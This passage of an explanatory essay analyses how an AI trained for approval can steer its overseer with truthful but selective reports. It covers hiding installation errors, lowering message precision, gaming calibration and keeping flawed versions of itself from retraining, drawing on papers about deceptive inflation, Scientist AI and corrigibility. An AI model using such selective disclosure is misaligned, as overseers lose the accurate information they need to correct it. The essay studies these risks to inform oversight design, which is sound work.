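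The result depends on the form of the reward. If she instead rewarded each report with her probability that the change was safe, every rule would earn 0.3 on average, so training would favor none of them. If she waited to learn whether each decision was right and rewarded only the right ones, full disclosure would earn the most.

Real evaluators often see only part of what a model has done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what models learn from these evaluators' feedback. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. Suppose she scores a failed installation at −5 and an untried one at 0. If she thinks the two are equally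 likely, she scores the missing package at −2.5. She would score a visible error at −5, so training favours hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any behaviour that looks best to her but isn't best has at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the model looks better by making her overestimate its performance more. In *overjustification*, the model makes her underestimate its performance less but makes the actual result worse, for instance by filling the log with detail she would rather not read.

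They also point out that the gap would close if the evaluator knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned as an ideal Bayesian, because her estimates would then be right on average. They call this case unrealistic. Even in that case, the prosecutor's rule would keep its advantage when the reward was a yes-or-no approval.

A developer can get better results by accounting for what the evaluator can't see. In four small trials where standard training had gone wrong, Lang and colleagues trained again with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs and got the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, her feedback fit more than one account of what she valued, so even a perfect model of her beliefs wasn't enough to determine the best behaviour.

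### How much must the AI care about approval?

The prosecutor cares only about convictions, but a developer might train an AI for both approval and accuracy. Suppose the AI receives a reward of w whenever the overseer approves a change and 1 − w whenever her decision is correct. Let x be the probability that she approves a safe change and y the probability that she approves an unsafe one.

She approves a share 0.3x + 0.7y of all changes and is right about a share 0.3x + 0.7(1 − y). Weighting the first by w and the second by 1 − w gives the AI's average payoff:

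0.3x + 0.7(1 − w) + 0.7(2w − 1)y.

The AI always chooses x = 1, since approving a safe change serves both aims. Its choice of y, for unsafe changes, depends on the sign of 2w − 1. If w is below 1/2, it chooses y = 0 and discloses everything. If w is above 1/2, it chooses the largest y the overseer will tolerate, 3/7, and she approves the full 60 percent of changes. If w is exactly 1/2, it is indifferent among values of y from 0 to 3/7.

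The overseer's accuracy drops abruptly at w = 0.5. She is right about every change at w = 0.49, but about only 70 percent at w = 0.51, the same as with an AI that cares only about approval. The AI gains w and loses 1 − w from each wrongful approval. Because these amounts are the same for every unsafe change, the AI wants either none of them approved or as many as possible. A developer who has trained an AI to care about accuracy "quite a lot" therefore can't predict much about the overseer's accuracy until he knows whether w is above or below 0.5.

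The dividing line depends on the overseer's values but not on the share of changes that are safe. Suppose she considers a wrongful approval nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection, so her action threshold is 0.9. Suppose also that the AI's second aim uses her scale, on which a wrongful rejection is a loss of 1. The AI then gains w from a wrongful approval and loses 9(1 − w), so steering is worthwhile for it only if w is above 0.9. In general, on this scale, the dividing line equals her action threshold.

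The weight on approval must also be low for each kind of decision, not just on average. Suppose an AI gives approval a weight of 0.1 for ordinary changes but 0.8 for changes to its own monitoring, which make up a tenth of all changes. If 30 percent of each kind are safe, the AI discloses everything about the ordinary changes but steers the overseer on the changes to monitoring. She judges 97 percent of all changes correctly, so an audit of all her decisions together would look reassuring. Yet she approves 60 percent of the changes to monitoring, and half of those she approves are unsafe.

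### A planner that can't lie or pick its facts

All the errors in the prosecutor's test favour him, so a regulator might require tests that err equally in both directions. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner under this kind of restriction. The planner, which could be a recommendation system, sends private messages to one customer after another about a product that is either good or bad. It doesn't know which, has no information that the customers lack, and can't lie or cherry-pick.

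The planner controls only the *precision* of each message, which is the probability that the message is correct. This probability is the same whether the product is good or bad. Each customer sees the precision chosen for her, as well as the precision chosen for each earlier customer and what that customer did. The planner incurs a penalty for moving the precision away from a baseline. An altruistic planner wants each customer to choose correctly, while a biased one wants them all to buy.

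With a single customer, the restriction reduces steering but doesn't end it. If she initially thinks the product is good with probability 0.3 and buys only when that probability is at least 0.5, she follows a message only if its precision is at least 0.7. At exactly 0.7, she buys 42 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under the prosecutor's one-sided test and 30 percent with a perfectly precise message. With the 0.7-precision message, her decisions are again correct 70 percent of the time, no more often than with no message.

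When customers arrive in sequence, the planner can also make its messages too vague to affect their choices. Suppose everyone thinks the product is good with probability 0.6, and the baseline precision is 0.8. At that precision, the first customer would follow her message and be right 80 percent of the time. If the penalty for lowering the precision is small, the planner lowers it to just under 0.6. The first customer then buys whatever her message is, so the next customer learns nothing from her purchase. He buys for the same reason she did, as does everyone after him, even if the product is bad.

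The table shows the biased planner's best policy with a baseline of 0.8. The exact cutoffs depend on the planner's costs and how much it values later sales.

| Shared belief that the product is good | What the biased planner does |
|---|---|
| Very low | Keeps the baseline and gives up, so nobody buys |
| Somewhat higher, up to 0.2 | Raises precision until the next customer takes notice, hoping for a favourable message |
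| 0.2 to 0.5 | Keeps messages precise enough to matter, but may go below the baseline |
| 0.5 up to a cutoff | Keeps messages precise enough to matter, hoping to build confidence |
| From that cutoff to 0.8 | Makes messages slightly too vague to matter, so everybody buys |
| Above 0.8 | Keeps the baseline, because everybody buys whatever the message |

An altruistic planner never gains by lowering precision.

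Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations using EXAONE Deep 32B, a 2025 model from LG, as the planner, the customers and a writer who turned each chosen precision into a short message about a car. The simulated planner's choices were within 10 percent of the calculated optimum at most levels of belief. When the car was bad, biased planners, both calculated and simulated, reduced customers' welfare, raising their losses from wrong choices 40 to 50 percent above the level with no intervention. If the car had been good, the same push to buy would often have helped customers.

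The simulations don't show a model discovering the tactic for itself, because the planner's instructions included its payoff formula and the option to lower precision. The simulations are also less strict than the theory. The writer knew whether the car was good and had a full fact sheet, and its instructions didn't forbid choosing which facts to include, so a vague message about a bad car could have been selective. No people took part as customers.

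### Who should choose the rule?

The overseer could write the rule herself. In the software example, she would ask for the whole truth about every change and be right every time. This assumes that she knows what evidence the AI could gather, can say precisely what she wants, and can check that she gets it. If she knows less than the AI about which tests exist and asks it to suggest some, the AI regains much of the choice.

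The overseer might prefer to set a standard and let the AI find a rule that meets it. One such standard is *calibration*, which requires, for example, that 80 percent of the changes the AI gives an 80 percent chance of being safe are safe. The prosecutor's rule meets this standard when its reports are stated as forecasts. Out of every hundred changes, the AI gives 60 a 50 percent chance of being safe, and 30 of those are safe. It gives the other 40 no chance of being safe, and none of them is.

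*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) uses an example to show that two quite different forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that, in the long run, an expert can pass a calibration test with any pattern of forecasts she could get by pooling cases and reporting their average. The prosecutor uses this same freedom. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives a method for learning the forecaster that best serves the sender among those that meet a related standard. That standard requires forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that lead a receiver to the same action.

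A score that rewards sharp forecasts would do better. The average squared error is 0.15 for the prosecutor's forecasts and zero for full disclosure. But the overseer has to know that zero was achievable. If the AI ran only a crude test, 0.15 may be the best score anyone could get from the results.

Suppose instead that the overseer requires full disclosure. The rule has to cover what the AI investigates as well as what it reports, because the prosecutor already discloses everything he finds and still steers the judge by choosing what to investigate. The rule also assumes that the overseer can absorb everything disclosed. The overjustifying assistant in Lang and colleagues' example discloses more than the evaluator wants to read. If the overseer needs a summary, whoever writes it again chooses what to leave out.

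The remaining approach is to give the adviser no stake in the decision. Bengio and colleagues propose this on behalf of LawZero, a nonprofit working on safe-by-design AI. The core of their "Scientist AI" is a *predictor* that estimates the probability that a statement is true given a fixed body of data. They call a predictor *honest* if its answers depend only on its starting assumptions, its data and the kind of model it is, not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be mistaken. They call a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions cause.

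Two features of the design are supposed to secure this, the first of which concerns the data. If a developer writes that a change is safe, the system records only that the developer wrote it. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the change being safe. An overseer who asks about the change should then get the predictor's own estimate rather than an imitation of what developers tend to say.

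The other is *consequence-invariant* training, which never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. That rules out rewards for approval. It also rules out saving several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best after release. A company that kept the version its customers approved of most would be choosing a reporting rule by its effect on them, even if it had trained each version flawlessly.

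An AI with w = 0 wants the overseer to decide correctly, whereas a disinterested predictor can forecast her decision but gains nothing by changing it.

Bengio and colleagues back the design with a theorem. They group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective, and show that the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The theorem itself takes both numbers as given. It also offers less comfort about a slight slant on one kind of decision, which wouldn't need much coordination.

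Other people can still use a disinterested predictor to steer decisions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone might engineer its data or starting assumptions to push decisions in a harmful direction, and their guarantee assumes that nobody has. A separate program also decides whether to release each answer. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same project, Bengio (2025) accepts that the system may withhold knowledge, though it won't lie. But a receiver can draw inferences from a withheld answer, so whoever sets the conditions for release is choosing part of a reporting rule. The design requires those conditions to be explicit and open to audit.

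The same program must also handle self-fulfilling predictions. If a forecast that a bank will fail would cause a run on it, and a forecast that it will survive would prevent one, either forecast would be accurate once published. An adviser with a stake in the outcome could pick the one it preferred without saying anything false. In LawZero's design, the audited program chooses between such forecasts.

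Much of this hasn't been built yet. Bengio and colleagues describe what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for it. They also concede that a predictor might have beliefs it can't put into words, which no question would reveal.

### Does the argument hold outside the model?

A designer might penalize the AI for steering. An AI that cares only about approval gains 1 from each wrongful approval. If the overseer audits 5 percent of the changes she approves, a penalty of more than 20 for each unsafe change she finds is enough to deter it. At w = 0.6, the AI gains only 0.2, so any penalty above 4 is enough. But too large a penalty makes the AI too cautious. With a penalty of 200, an AI that cares only about approval would prefer rejection unless a change is at least 90 percent likely to be safe, while the overseer would accept 50 percent.

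Such a fine punishes bad outcomes, so the overseer has to be able to recognise them afterwards. A fine for withholding results is easier to administer, but it doesn't apply to an AI that never ran the test. To deter that, she would have to punish the decision not to investigate, which requires knowing what a better investigation would have found.

An AI can commit to a reporting rule even though nobody can list every state of a real software project in advance. Its fixed weights give a response to any input, including unforeseen ones, and a steering rule only has to separate changes the overseer would want from those she wouldn't. Unforeseen states are a more serious problem for an overseer who writes the rule herself, because she will leave gaps. Suppose her rule demands the full truth but covers only 80 percent of changes, she can't tell which, and the AI reports "passed" for all the others.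 A "passed" change is then safe with probability 0.68, so she approves 44 of every 100 changes, 14 of them wrongly.

Overseers also aren't ideal Bayesians, and they seldom know the exact rule. So 60 percent is a poor forecast of what would happen in practice, though it could be too low as well as too high. An overseer's errors can protect her or hurt her, and training the AI for approval would adapt it to whichever errors she made. Jain and Perchet consider a decision-maker who learns from experience which responses have done well on average, instead of testing the expert's forecasts. The expert can guarantee at least the payoff she would get under a calibration test, and sometimes gets strictly more.

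An AI may also have no preference about the decision, but the argument doesn't need it to have one in any psychological sense. The weight w can describe what training selected for, and a model selected purely for approvals will report like one with w = 1 whether or not it wants anything. An adviser with no stake at all has no reason to steer or to inform, because it is indifferent between silence and any other reporting rule. LawZero's predictor therefore needs accuracy as a separate training target.

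### Is open steering manipulation?

The overseer in the software example knows the AI's goal and how it reports. She reads only truthful messages and draws the right conclusions from them. Whether the AI is manipulating her depends on the definition of manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. The prosecutor's rule seems to count as rational persuasion by this standard, since it depends on the overseer reasoning well.

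The design of their experiments, which involved 10,101 people, fits this reading. The baseline already included one-sided evidence, because the comparison group read information cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one option. The researchers then tested how much further a conversation with a model would move people.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If the overseer's reasoning is intact, only the outcome can be harmful, and whether it is depends on the comparison. She does no worse than with no report, but much worse than with the full facts. They note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A published reporting rule that the overseer understands appears to involve neither practice.

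Other accounts of manipulation focus on secrecy. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A rationally persuaded person understands how and why her beliefs changed. The overseer does too if she knows the reporting rule. But if the error rate is in an appendix that the AI expects her not to read, the same messages start to look like manipulation. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between persuasion and manipulation when a persuader uses facts selectively.

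Many definitions of deception also require intent, which is hard to attribute to a language model. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by calling deception *strategic* if it varies with rewards or instructions. The same test works for a reporting rule. When the weight on approval rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the AI switches from full disclosure to the prosecutor's rule, so its withholding is strategic regardless of what happens inside it. It still isn't deception in Jones and Bergen's sense, because the overseer ends up with no false beliefs.

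*Corrigibility*, an AI's openness to correction by the people responsible for it, requires more than truthful reports. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent whose goal is to keep its principal, the person in charge, able to correct it. In one scene, the agent has been thinking about a bird outside the window and considers reporting those thoughts in case they contain a mistake. It decides not to, partly because the distraction might subtly disempower the principal. A truthful agent can therefore fail by this standard if it says too much or too little for the principal to stay in control.

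*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has its corrigible agent send a truthful, minimum-impact message, then wait for the human's decision. The prosecutor's rule meets the truthfulness condition, so the minimum-impact condition would have to exclude it. The paper also proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results. An agent can meet every condition and still do harm if a careless overseer always tells it to go ahead.

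The accounts differ most when the decision is about the AI itself. Suppose the overseer must either keep each new version of the AI or send it back for retraining, and 30 of every 100 versions are free of serious flaws. Under the prosecutor's rule she keeps 60, including 30 flawed ones that she would have sent back had she known about the flaws. She reasoned correctly and nobody hid the rule from her, so this isn't manipulation under either the account based on bypassing reason or the one based on secrecy. But the AI chose what she could find out, so 30 flawed versions went uncorrected, which corrigibility is supposed to prevent.
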